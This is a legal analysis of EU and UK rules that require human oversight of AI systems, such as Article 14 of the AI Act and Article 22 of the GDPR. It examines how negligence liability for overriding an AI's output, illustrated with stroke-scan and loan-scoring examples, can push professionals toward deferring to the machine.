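# Mandatory human oversight of AI and negligence liability for overriding it

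## One decision under two sets of rules

Human oversight of AI means having a person who can check an AI system's output and reject it. Some laws now make it compulsory. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires it for the systems the Act regulates most strictly, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. Negligence law, which is far older and not specific to AI, makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. Both are relevant when a person overrules an AI system, the system turns out to have been right, and somebody gets hurt.

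Suppose a 50-year-old patient arrives in an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms that suggest a stroke. If a clot is blocking an artery in the brain, the drug t-PA may dissolve it, but it only helps if the patient gets it within a few hours. If the patient is bleeding into the brain, t-PA could make the bleeding worse, so the physician orders a CT scan to rule out a bleed. An AI system flags a bleed on the scan, but the radiologist who interprets it sees none.

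The clinical details come from a mock malpractice case. Michael Bernstein of Brown University's medical school and Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall, used it in a study where members of the public acted as jurors (AJMC, 2026). *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a version in which the AI system flags the bleed, the radiologist does not, and the patient suffers irreversible brain damage.

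The radiologist can follow the AI system or override it, which means deciding against its output in this case. For simplicity, we assume that a patient without a bleed has a clot, and that the physician acts on whatever the radiologist reports.

| The radiologist | The truth | What happens to the patient | Who might sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI system | AI right: there is a bleed | The physician withholds t-PA; the reading harms nobody | Nobody |
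| Follows the AI system | AI wrong: there is no bleed | The patient goes without t-PA and may lose brain function that the drug could have saved | The patient, against the radiologist and the hospital, and perhaps against the company behind the AI system |
| Overrides the AI system | AI right: there is a bleed | t-PA worsens the bleed; irreversible brain damage | The patient or the family, against the radiologist and the hospital |
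| Overrides the AI system | AI wrong: there is no bleed | The patient gets t-PA in time; the reading harms nobody | Nobody |

Both kinds of mistake harm patients, but the harm is easier to see when a patient suddenly bleeds after a wrong override than when a false flag keeps a patient from getting t-PA. The patient who missed the treatment may never learn that the flag was false. If the AI system finds nothing and the radiologist sees a bleed, the harms are reversed, and wrongly deferring to the AI leads to the hemorrhage. The table also leaves out that many doctors would delay the decision by getting another scan or a second opinion. Bernstein told Bettelheim that one concern is this sort of "defensive medicine", which adds costs and makes patients anxious.

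### What a patient has to prove

According to FindLaw's *What Are the Elements of Negligence?*, a person is negligent if they fail to take the care we expect of an ordinary or reasonable person in the same situation. To win, the person suing (the plaintiff) must prove all four elements of negligence against the person sued (the defendant). LawShelf's *Elements of Negligence* lists the elements in American law as duty, breach, causation and damages.

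*Duty* means that the defendant owed the plaintiff reasonable care. A radiologist who reads a patient's scan owes that patient care, and the parties are unlikely to argue the point at length in court.

*Breach* means falling below the standard of care, the level of care that a court expects of a reasonable person or, for a professional, a reasonable member of that profession. The standard varies between American states and between types of negligence. Competent radiologists miss things, and because the standard concerns conduct, a miss is a breach only if a reasonable radiologist in the same position would have done better. It is far less settled how a reasonable radiologist would respond to a flag from an AI system, and some legal scholars argue that negligence law will eventually compel deference to the machine.

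For *causation*, Canada's Supreme Court requires a plaintiff to show that the breach caused the damage "in fact and in law" (as quoted by the UBC Wiki). Causation in fact usually depends on what would have happened without the breach. A bleed can destroy brain tissue even without t-PA, so the patient has to show that a correct report would have led to a better outcome. In the row where the radiologist wrongly follows the AI system, the patient has to show that t-PA would have worked, which is no easier. Causation in law depends mostly on foreseeability. VCU Pressbooks' *Negligence Torts* gives the example of a house painter who has a mishap with a paint bucket above a parked car. If the car's owner has a heart attack as a result, the painter probably isn't liable for the heart attack, because it wasn't reasonably foreseeable. A hemorrhage after a missed bleed is foreseeable, since the physician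 ordered the scan to prevent it.

*Damage* means actual harm. Without it there is no claim, however bad the conduct. If the radiologist accepts the flag without opening the scan and the flag is correct, the work is careless, but no patient can sue over it.

The hospital can be liable even if its managers did everything right. An employer is generally liable for its staff's negligence in the course of their work, a rule that lawyers call vicarious liability. In an example from VCU Pressbooks, a painter's employer owed the homeowner a duty of care and "personally did nothing to breach that duty", but is still liable for the painter's negligence. The usual justifications are that the employer profits from the work, controls how people do it and can insure against the losses. Many American radiologists are contractors rather than employees, which can complicate the claim. A hospital can also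 be negligent in its own right, for instance if it buys a poor system or gives its radiologists no time to check the output.

Most of this vocabulary is American or Canadian, while the AI Act is a European law. European countries have their own rules on liability for fault, mostly in civil codes, and judges rather than juries normally apply them. But they decide much the same question, which is whether the defendant took proper care.

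### Why legislators wanted a person in charge

An oversight mandate is a legal rule under which a person must be able to reject an AI system's output, or must make the decision themselves. It applies from the day the system goes into use, whether or not anyone is harmed, whereas a negligence suit follows an injury. A regulator enforcing a mandate should therefore worry about a radiologist who never opened the scan, even if no patient was injured and a negligence lawyer would have no case.

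Three parties matter under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the provider as the party that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority for professional purposes. The overseer (the Act has no single word for this role) is the person the deployer assigns to check the output. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires that person to have "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as support. In the example, the software company is the provider, the hospital is the deployer and the radiologist is the overseer. The roles can overlap. A hospital that builds its own bleed detector and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer, and a radiologist in solo practice may be both deployer and overseer.

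The mandate covers high-risk AI systems, which face the Act's strictest requirements. Software that reads scans will nearly always be among them. According to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, a medical device counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, and most diagnostic imaging software needs such an assessment. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the obligations for AI in these products start on 2 August 2028, under a delay approved in June 2026 by the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Medical devices may still get lighter rules. The European Parliament's health committee voted on a reform of the device rules on 3 December 2026, and the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could put patients at risk.

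The legislators' most plainly stated reason for requiring oversight is safety. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that persist after the Act's other requirements have been met. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements, which range from risk management and data governance to accuracy and cybersecurity. The overseer is thus meant to catch errors that better engineering did not remove. The idea predates the Act: the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* traces it to the 2019 AI Principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which presented oversight as a guard against misuse and unintended uses. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital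 73* reproduces the legislators' explanation that the overseer should be able to make informed decisions about "if, when and how to intervene".

The words "fundamental rights" include human dignity, according to a note in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The argument from dignity is that nobody should have to accept a serious decision about their life from a machine when no person has considered their case. This probably matters more to someone refused a loan or a job than to a stroke patient, who mostly wants the scan read correctly.

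The Act's text addresses accountability less explicitly, but its structure supports it. A person with authority accepts or rejects the output and can be questioned afterwards. Article 26 also requires the hospital to keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls, generally for at least six months, so the flag that the radiologist rejected may still be on file when the patient's lawyer asks for it. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, quoted by Bettelheim, object that responsibility "unduly shifts" to the human operator because people perceive the operator as being in control.

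If an AI system becomes better at reading scans than the radiologist, the safety case for letting the radiologist overrule it gets weaker, and at some level of accuracy may disappear. The dignity case and the wish to have a person who answers for the result don't depend on who reads scans better.

Human oversight depends on the overseer actually checking the AI's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of this tendency, which matters most where the AI system only gives advice and a person makes the decision. Deference is broader and means accepting the output because it is the AI's, whatever one's own judgment says. A radiologist can study a scan, disagree with the AI's flag, and still defer to it because agreeing seems safer in court.

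### Contradiction or conflict of incentives

The law may or may not be punishing the radiologist for doing what it requires, and describing the situation that way conflates two different problems.

Two rules strictly contradict each other when one requires what the other forbids. For example, a hypothetical statute could require radiologists to follow their own reading whenever it differed from the AI system's, while a negligence rule treated every departure from a correct flag as a breach. A radiologist who disagreed with a correct flag would then have to break one of the two rules.

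In a conflict of incentives, one rule grants a power and another discourages people from using it. Suppose a city gives tenants the right to report bad housing to an inspector, but also lets landlords decline to renew any lease without giving a reason. If a tenant complains and the landlord then declines to renew, neither has broken a rule. But tenants notice, and after a while they stop reporting bad housing.

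Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be "enabled" to disregard, override or reverse an output, wording that describes a power rather than a duty. Negligence law penalises overrides only when they are careless. On the face of it, a radiologist who studies the scan properly and rejects the AI's flag for a good reason could satisfy both. Whether that holds in practice depends on what courts count as a good reason once the flag has proved correct. It also depends on whom each rule binds, since a strict contradiction requires one person to be subject to both rules. The AI Act's duties fall on providers and deployers, while a patient can sue the radiologist personally. Even without a strict contradiction, if fear of lawsuits stops a hospital's radiologists from ever overriding the AI, the hospital may be failing to provide the oversight the Act requires, though nobody ordered them to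 defer.

Negligence law is meant to deter careless decisions, so it is reasonable for overriding an AI system to carry some legal risk. The problem arises when that risk is out of proportion to the harm, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that when the AI system flags a bleed and the radiologist sees none, the AI system is right one time in ten, and that a wrong override does five times as much harm as a wrong deference. Overriding then has an expected harm of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, compared with 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for following the flag, so patients do better if the radiologist overrides. If a wrong override also costs the radiologist five times as much in liability as a wrong deference, overriding is better for the radiologist too. But if it costs *twenty* times as much, overriding has an expected legal cost of 0.1 × 20 = 2, compared with 0.9 for following, and a radiologist who wants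 to stay out of court will follow a flag that is probably false.

No rule in that example requires the radiologist to defer to the AI, yet the patient still loses the benefit of the radiologist's judgment. If the rules contradict each other, a court or legislature has to decide which one gives way. If they only create opposing incentives, both can stay in force, but the legal consequences of wrongly overriding the AI have to change relative to those of wrongly deferring to it. The rest of this report considers which description fits current law, and the answer may differ between oversight mandates.

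## What Article 14 of the AI Act requires, and of whom

Article 14 requires the provider to build a system that a person can oversee, and Article 26 requires the deployer to find somebody competent to oversee it. Article 14 contains no instructions to the overseer, and neither article has a rule about when the overseer should override the system. The lack of such a rule matters a good deal for whether the AI Act can contradict negligence law.

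### The provider's design duty

In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 14(1) requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use, including with suitable interface tools. It doesn't specify who must comply, but Article 16(a) puts the duty on the provider, as Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer at the Polish firm Wardyński & Partners, explains in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*. Wojdyło adds that providers only have to make oversight possible. They don't expressly have to build a system that stops working when nobody is overseeing it, so a bleed detector that keeps flagging scans with no radiologist on duty may still comply with Article 14.

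Article 14(2) requires human oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks from the system's intended use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. A company that sells its bleed detector as a second reader can predict that some tired radiologists will let the software read alone, so its oversight measures have to allow for that.

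Under Article 14(3), oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system, for example by hiding the flag until the radiologist has recorded a reading, or identify one for the deployer to carry out, such as sending every disagreement to a second radiologist. It can also do both. The built-in measure works in every hospital that buys the software, but the second reading depends on the hospital having another radiologist available at night.

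Article 14(4) lists five things that the overseer must be able to do. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Point | What the provider must enable the overseer to do | With a bleed detector |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Notice that the number of flags doubled after the hospital changed scanners |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that fifty correct flags in a row make the next one easy to accept unchecked |
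| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "87" is the probability of a bleed or a score on some other scale |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Report no bleed despite the flag |
| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop | Switch it off after a faulty update without losing any scans |

The provider must enable all this "as appropriate and proportionate". Wojdyło takes "proportionate" to refer to how intensive the oversight must be, so a low-risk system might need only periodic checks, while a highly autonomous one with serious effects might need constant monitoring. "Appropriate", on this reading, means that the measures must suit the kind of system. For instance, if a system's effects are easy to undo, the provider might not have to offer the option of not using it in a particular case. Wojdyło warns against using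 the phrase as an excuse to leave measures out, and accepts that some fast systems will have to run more slowly so that a person can properly oversee them.

The phrase adjusts what the provider has to supply. It doesn't require an override to be proportionate, and it doesn't give courts a test for whether a particular override was justified.

### A power to override with no rule for using it

Point (d) applies "in any particular situation", so a provider presumably can't restrict overrides to cases where the software itself reports low confidence. But the Act sets no threshold at which the overseer should step in, no requirement to give reasons, and no rule that the person's reading prevails when the person and the software disagree. The same bleed detector could satisfy point (d) whether a radiologist overrides it every day or not once in ten years.

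Article 14(5) does make a human check compulsory for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate. Even for this check, the Act doesn't specify how good a match must be before the two people should confirm it.

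The radiologist in the stroke example therefore does not breach Article 14 by following the flag or by overriding it. Even if a court treated every override of a correct flag as a breach of the standard of care, the radiologist could comply by always deferring, and would still not violate the AI Act. So the wording of Article 14 does not strictly contradict even that negligence rule.

How closely a person has to watch is more disputed. Wojdyło distinguishes three models from ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019. A human *in the loop* must actively take part in a decision before anything happens. A human *on the loop* monitors a system that can act alone. A human *in command* supervises the system as a whole and decides whether to use it, without necessarily looking at individual cases.

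Wojdyło concludes that Article 14 imposes no general duty to keep a human in the loop, and treats a human on the loop as a safe approach for most systems, except those whose outputs nobody can undo. In Wojdyło's example, an AI system monitors several thousand students during an exam and removes those it catches cheating. A removed student loses the chance to take the exam, so the overseer must be able to review each case before the removal takes effect. Wojdyło argues that if Article 14(4)(d) instead required every output to be reversible, it would effectively ban many high-risk systems, including some medical devices.

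Spain's AI supervisory agency is stricter. In a non-binding guide to human oversight, AESIA (2025) says that a human in the loop is usually recommended for high-risk uses, even when there are many decisions, and advises against leaving review until afterwards. One of its examples is an insulin pump where a doctor must approve or adjust each dose the software proposes. The bleed detector is acceptable on either view because it only advises, and the radiologist reports before anybody gives t-PA.

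### What the deployer owes

Article 26 sets out the hospital's duties and probably requires it to oversee the system, but the wording is surprisingly unclear. Read literally, Article 26(2) specifies what sort of person must do the overseeing, without saying that somebody must. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. Wojdyło's In Principle article calls the omission an essential defect of the Act and sets out how a deployer might argue that oversight is optional, before rejecting the argument. Article 26(1) supports that conclusion because it obliges deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures. Article 27 also requires some deployers to describe how they implement oversight, which would make little sense if they could skip it, and the recitals treat oversight as necessary to mitigate risk.

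The hospital must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator) without undue delay, and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The duty to suspend use is the closest the Act comes to a general rule on when to stop trusting a system, but it binds the hospital and concerns the system as a whole, so it does not help a radiologist who doubts one flag on one scan. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules of financial services law.

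None of these duties falls on the overseer personally. The provider must enable the radiologist to oversee the system, and the hospital must train and support them. A radiologist in solo practice owes the Article 26 duties, but as a deployer. AESIA's guide places final responsibility for a prediction or decision on the people who interact with the system, but the Act contains no such rule. AESIA also advises that the system record both what the AI proposed and what the person finally did.

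### Who pays the fines

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, a provider that breaches Article 16 or a deployer that breaches Article 26 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the *lower* figure, so one with a turnover of €20 million would pay at most €600,000. The 2026 amendments extended this lower cap to somewhat larger "small mid-caps".

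Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a public hospital may face a much smaller fine than a private one, or none. Article 99 does not expose an employed radiologist to these fines. Authorities consider the harm people suffered when setting a fine. Whether an injured patient can base a civil claim on the same breach is a separate question.

### Requiring awareness of automation bias

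Point (b) is harder to enforce than the rest of Article 14(4) because it concerns the overseer's state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They found little in the legislative history to explain why legislators named this bias and no other.

The easiest way to comply would be to add a line to the manual warning radiologists not to rely on the software too much. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will do this. They argue that it shouldn't be enough, because Article 14(1) requires *effective* oversight, and a regulator can't judge effectiveness without asking whether the warning worked. On their reading, evidence that automation bias occurred could count against the provider. But point (b) mentions only awareness, and a radiologist can know all about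 automation bias and still accept a false flag. Their argument therefore depends heavily on the word "effectively" in Article 14(1).

The provider must enable awareness of automation bias, but it controls only some of the causes, such as the interface and the instructions. Psychologists also link automation bias to workload, tiredness, training and task complexity, and the hospital has far more influence over those. Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading Article 26(2) together with Article 14, so that deployers must also enable awareness as far as they control the causes. That is plausible, since a hospital that gives a radiologist thirty seconds per scan has probably not provided "the necessary support" that Article 26(2) requires.

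Their point about overcorrection matters for liability. The Act names automation bias, but not *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when it is more accurate. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this omission may reflect a choice to tolerate human errors as long as machines don't take over the decisions. A provider worried about point (b) might then design its software to encourage doubt, for example by displaying a reliability warning beside each flag. If radiologists reject more correct flags as a result, the consequences fall on the hospital and on patients who get t-PA despite a bleed. The Act may thus push providers to encourage overrides while the fear of a lawsuit pushes radiologists to defer, and there is no reason to expect the two pressures to balance.

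A radiologist's acceptance of one false flag from an AI is weak evidence of automation bias, because the radiologist might have misread the scan without the AI. Establishing a bias usually requires evidence from many decisions, and Laux and Ruschemeier think that re-enacting the work as an experiment would generally cost too much. They expect regulators and courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers were told and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention.

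In some fields it isn't clear what the right answer was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider treats hiring software as fair if it selects minority candidates at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. The software picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%. That fails the provider's test, but one more woman or one fewer man would change the result, and EU discrimination law doesn't apply a fixed 80% rule. An overseer who accepts the list may be biased towards the machine or may have made a sensible judgment. With a brain scan, by contrast, later evidence will often show whether there was a bleed.

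Testing overseers in advance looks more promising. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, which makes the software produce some wrong outputs in a test environment so the deployer can see whether its staff catch them. Say a hospital plants 20 false flags for a bleed and its radiologists accept 12. If they wrongly report a bleed on only 2 of the same scans when reading without the software, the regulator has decent evidence that they rely on it too much. The test should also include correct flags, because otherwise a radiologist who rejects every flag would get a perfect score.

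A regulator could therefore enforce quite a lot without having to establish what anyone was thinking. It could inspect the interface, the instructions, the training records and the time staff have for each case, and ask for test results. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* cautions that traditional compliance testing can't easily deal with such requirements. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, which would let the requirements change as the evidence does.

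### The position in December 2026

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The "AI omnibus", an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, the first of which would have applied on 2 August. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, meaning the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in the regulated products of Annex I, including medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, but it softened a separate duty, so that companies must now support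 their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure it.

The draft guidelines the Commission published on 19 May 2026 cover which systems count as high-risk, but not how to oversee them. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that guidelines on compliance will follow. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final classification guidelines. Under the drafts, the law firm Arthur Cox explains, a company can't take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer, because the reviewer doesn't change what the system is for.

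The technical standard is further along. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, came out on 7 August 2026, and the public could comment until 7 October. Once a standard is final and the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. The draft has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs. It also has a clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it, which partly meets what Laux and Ruschemeier want. However, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it may do less about understaffed hospitals. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) have allowed themselves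 to skip the usual formal vote on late AI standards if the public enquiry goes well, and to leave comments for the next version.

Medical devices could still leave the regime before 2028. Of the products in Annex I, only those in Section A face the full high-risk rules, and the omnibus moved machinery to Section B. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, requires the Commission to write the Act's high-risk design requirements, including Article 14, into machinery law instead. The list of provisions to carry over doesn't include Article 26.

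Medical devices stayed in Section A, with a compromise. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a mechanism for limiting the AI Act where sectoral law has similar requirements for AI. Under the omnibus's recitals, the Commission may use this mechanism only where the other law protects people equally well, so it would need to find an equivalent of Article 14 in device law before switching off Article 14 for scan-reading software. The reform of the device rules that the Commission proposed in December 2025 goes further and would move medical devices to Section B too. It is now before Parliament, which still has to agree on a final text with the Council. If devices moved on the same terms as machinery, the software company would still have to let the radiologist override the flag, but the AI Act would no longer require the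 hospital to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence and authority.

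## Rules that forbid a machine to decide alone

Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since May 2018, so unlike Article 14 of the AI Act, it already has case law. Article 22 restricts decisions made without human involvement, whereas Article 14 requires only that someone be able to step in. Article 22 also covers any software that uses personal data, AI or not. Hospitals rarely run into it because a radiologist normally reads a scan before anybody acts on it. The best-known cases involve lenders and ride-hailing companies, which run into it more often.

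### The restriction and its exceptions

The GDPR gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in its recitals is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The duty to comply falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how it uses the personal data. For a loan decision, the controller is the lender, not the loan officer.

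The EU's data protection regulators treat Article 22 as a general prohibition, although the word "right" suggests that an applicant has to object before it has any effect. They took this position in joint guidelines, which they revised in 2018, and the EU Court of Justice later agreed. A lender can therefore breach Article 22 even if no applicant complains.

A controller may still leave such a decision entirely to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The regulators read the contract exception narrowly and don't consider automation necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. They accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to draw up a shortlist. A lender with a few hundred applications a month and a team of loan officers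 would find it harder to show that automation is necessary. Consent must be freely given, and applicants have little choice if they can't get a loan any other way.

A controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. If the controller relies on a law instead, that law must provide suitable safeguards. For health data and other sensitive categories, the controller also needs the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A hospital would have few ways to justify letting its bleed detector decide alone.

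A loan officer can enter the process at two points. If the officer takes a real part before the lender decides, the decision is not solely automated, so Article 22 does not restrict it. If the lender automates the decision under an exception, the officer might not see the file until a refused applicant asks for a review.

### More than a token gesture

Under the regulators' guidelines, a lender cannot avoid Article 22 by paying somebody to click "confirm". Human involvement must be meaningful, which means the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the software's output without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

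The regulators' test is stricter than asking whether the process would stop without a person. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a person a "gate" if the process can't produce a decision without them, and a "switch" if it runs by default but they can intervene. They note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as demanding a gate, and argue that Article 14 demands something closer to a switch. On their definition, a mandatory sign-off makes the person a gate "however routine" it is. The clerk who confirms every refusal would be a gate, since no refusal goes out without the click, but would fail the regulators' test. Baum and Laux accept that being in the right position is typically not enough, because the person also needs the capacity, information and authority to make it effective.

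They also distinguish people who form their own judgment alongside the machine from people who base their judgment only on its output. A loan officer who sees payslips and bank statements can have a reason to disagree with a credit score, but one who sees only the score would be guessing, so the authority to change the outcome means little.

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a person known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete some entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and broadly explained its method, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions. When the data protection authority in Hesse took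 no action against SCHUFA, OQ sued the authority. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then referred the case to the Court of Justice.

Under SCHUFA's argument, the agency would escape Article 22 because it made no decision, and the lender could escape it by having an employee sign the refusal. The lender also couldn't explain the score to the applicant, because it generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated it.

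The Court closed the gap on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, by holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. To establish the effect on the applicant, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

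The Court gave no percentage above which a lender draws "strongly" on a score, and national courts must decide, as a question of fact, how a particular lender uses its scores. It also left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether German law on credit scoring supplied a valid exception. The judgment concerns the agency's conduct, so it doesn't settle whether a bank that follows the score also breaches Article 22.

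The judgment also fits imperfectly with the regulators' guidelines. Suppose an agency's score is very accurate, and a careful officer at the lender who reads every file agrees with it 97% of the time. The lender would probably satisfy the guidelines, because the officer's involvement looks meaningful. But the lender's decisions still track the score almost perfectly, so a court might hold that the lender draws strongly on the score and that the agency has therefore made an automated decision. The outcome depends largely on whether "draws strongly" describes how often the lender and the score agree, or how much the score contributed to the lender's reasoning. The second reading seems to me better policy, because the first penalises agencies for being accurate, but the judgment doesn't clearly adopt it.

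### The Uber and Ola rulings

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at the reviewers when it ruled on 4 April 2023 on claims by drivers for Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud. It argued that employees on its risk team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

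The appeal court held that Uber had failed to show that the review was much more than a purely symbolic act. Uber hadn't explained what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had, and nobody had heard the drivers' side before closing their accounts. In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to explain how it used fraud probability scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions about drivers.

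In practice, a company has to prove that its reviewers did something, not just that its organisation chart includes a risk team. In October 2023 a lower court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties because it had not given two drivers the information that the appeal court had ordered it to provide. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links a later fine of €825 million on Uber to Article 22.

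### How fear of liability can turn an assisted decision into an automated one

Suppose a lender's software scores 1,000 loan applications and recommends refusing 200. Loan officers check the 200 files and may approve any of them. Judging on the merits, they would approve 30, perhaps because the applicant has just moved to a better-paid job. Of those 30 borrowers, 24 would repay and earn the lender €1,500 each, while 6 would default and cost it €4,000 each. The overrides would earn the lender a net €12,000 (24 × €1,500 − 6 × €4,000).

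An individual officer has less reason to like this arrangement. If a borrower defaults after an override, the officer has to explain why they ignored the score, and the borrower may claim that the lender should never have granted the loan. If the officer follows the score and turns away somebody who would have repaid, probably nobody finds out. Suppose one borrower sues, the officers hear about it, and they now approve only 2 of the 30.

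| | Before the lawsuit | After the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended refusals | 200 | 200 |
| Overrides | 30 | 2 |
| Recommended refusals that officers follow | 170 (85%) | 198 (99%) |

The officers still have the same authority and read the same files, but they hardly influence the result any more. The lender may therefore be making solely automated decisions without having chosen to. It would then need an exception. It can hardly argue that automation is necessary when it already employs people to decide these cases, and it probably never asked for explicit consent, because it thought its officers were deciding. Without an exception, it is in breach and faces a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Refused applicants might also claim damages under Article 82 of the GDPR.

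The link between fear of liability and a breach of Article 22 is the author's own inference. Neither the SCHUFA judgment nor the Amsterdam rulings deal with why staff follow a machine. The later part of the argument has better support, because the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, warns in its guidance on AI that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output.

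The 99% figure alone doesn't prove a breach. If the officers had studied the files and honestly found only two good cases, they would have followed the score just as often, and their involvement would have been real. The problem is that they refused 28 applicants they thought creditworthy. A regulator can't observe what the officers thought, but it can check how long they spent on each file and whether they recorded reasons. A sudden fall in overrides after a lawsuit, with no improvement in the score, would also be fairly good evidence of a breach.

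This is a worse position than under Article 14, where no one is in breach merely because a radiologist always defers to the AI. Here, loan officers who defer because they fear negligence liability can put the lender in breach of the rule against letting a machine decide alone. The two bodies of law don't strictly contradict each other, because the lender can comply with both, for example by protecting officers who override for a documented reason.

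EU consumer credit law gives borrowers some protection that doesn't depend on where this line falls. Under Directive 2023/2225, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, consumers can request human intervention, including an explanation and a review of the decision, whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness *involves* automated processing of personal data. The lender in the example would have to give applicants a review on request both before and after the lawsuit. But the reviewer might be as nervous about overriding the score as the first officer was.

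### The British reform

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D. These put the regulators' test into statute, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations about which cases qualify.

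The ICO's guidance on AI, which it first wrote under the old Article 22, is much more specific. Reviewers should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, and consider all the available input data as well as additional factors. They need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. The ICO also advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers accept and reject the output. A lender that followed this advice would notice the fall from 30 overrides to 2.

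The Act makes little change to the test for whether a decision is automated, but more to what the law requires when it is. A British lender no longer needs one of the three exceptions to automate a significant decision, unless it uses sensitive data such as health records or relies on certain grounds for processing. It must tell the applicant about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. If its officers stop exercising judgment, the lender doesn't automatically break the law, but it does if it fails to provide those safeguards. That is quite likely if it still believes its officers are making the decisions.

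### The EU's pending amendments

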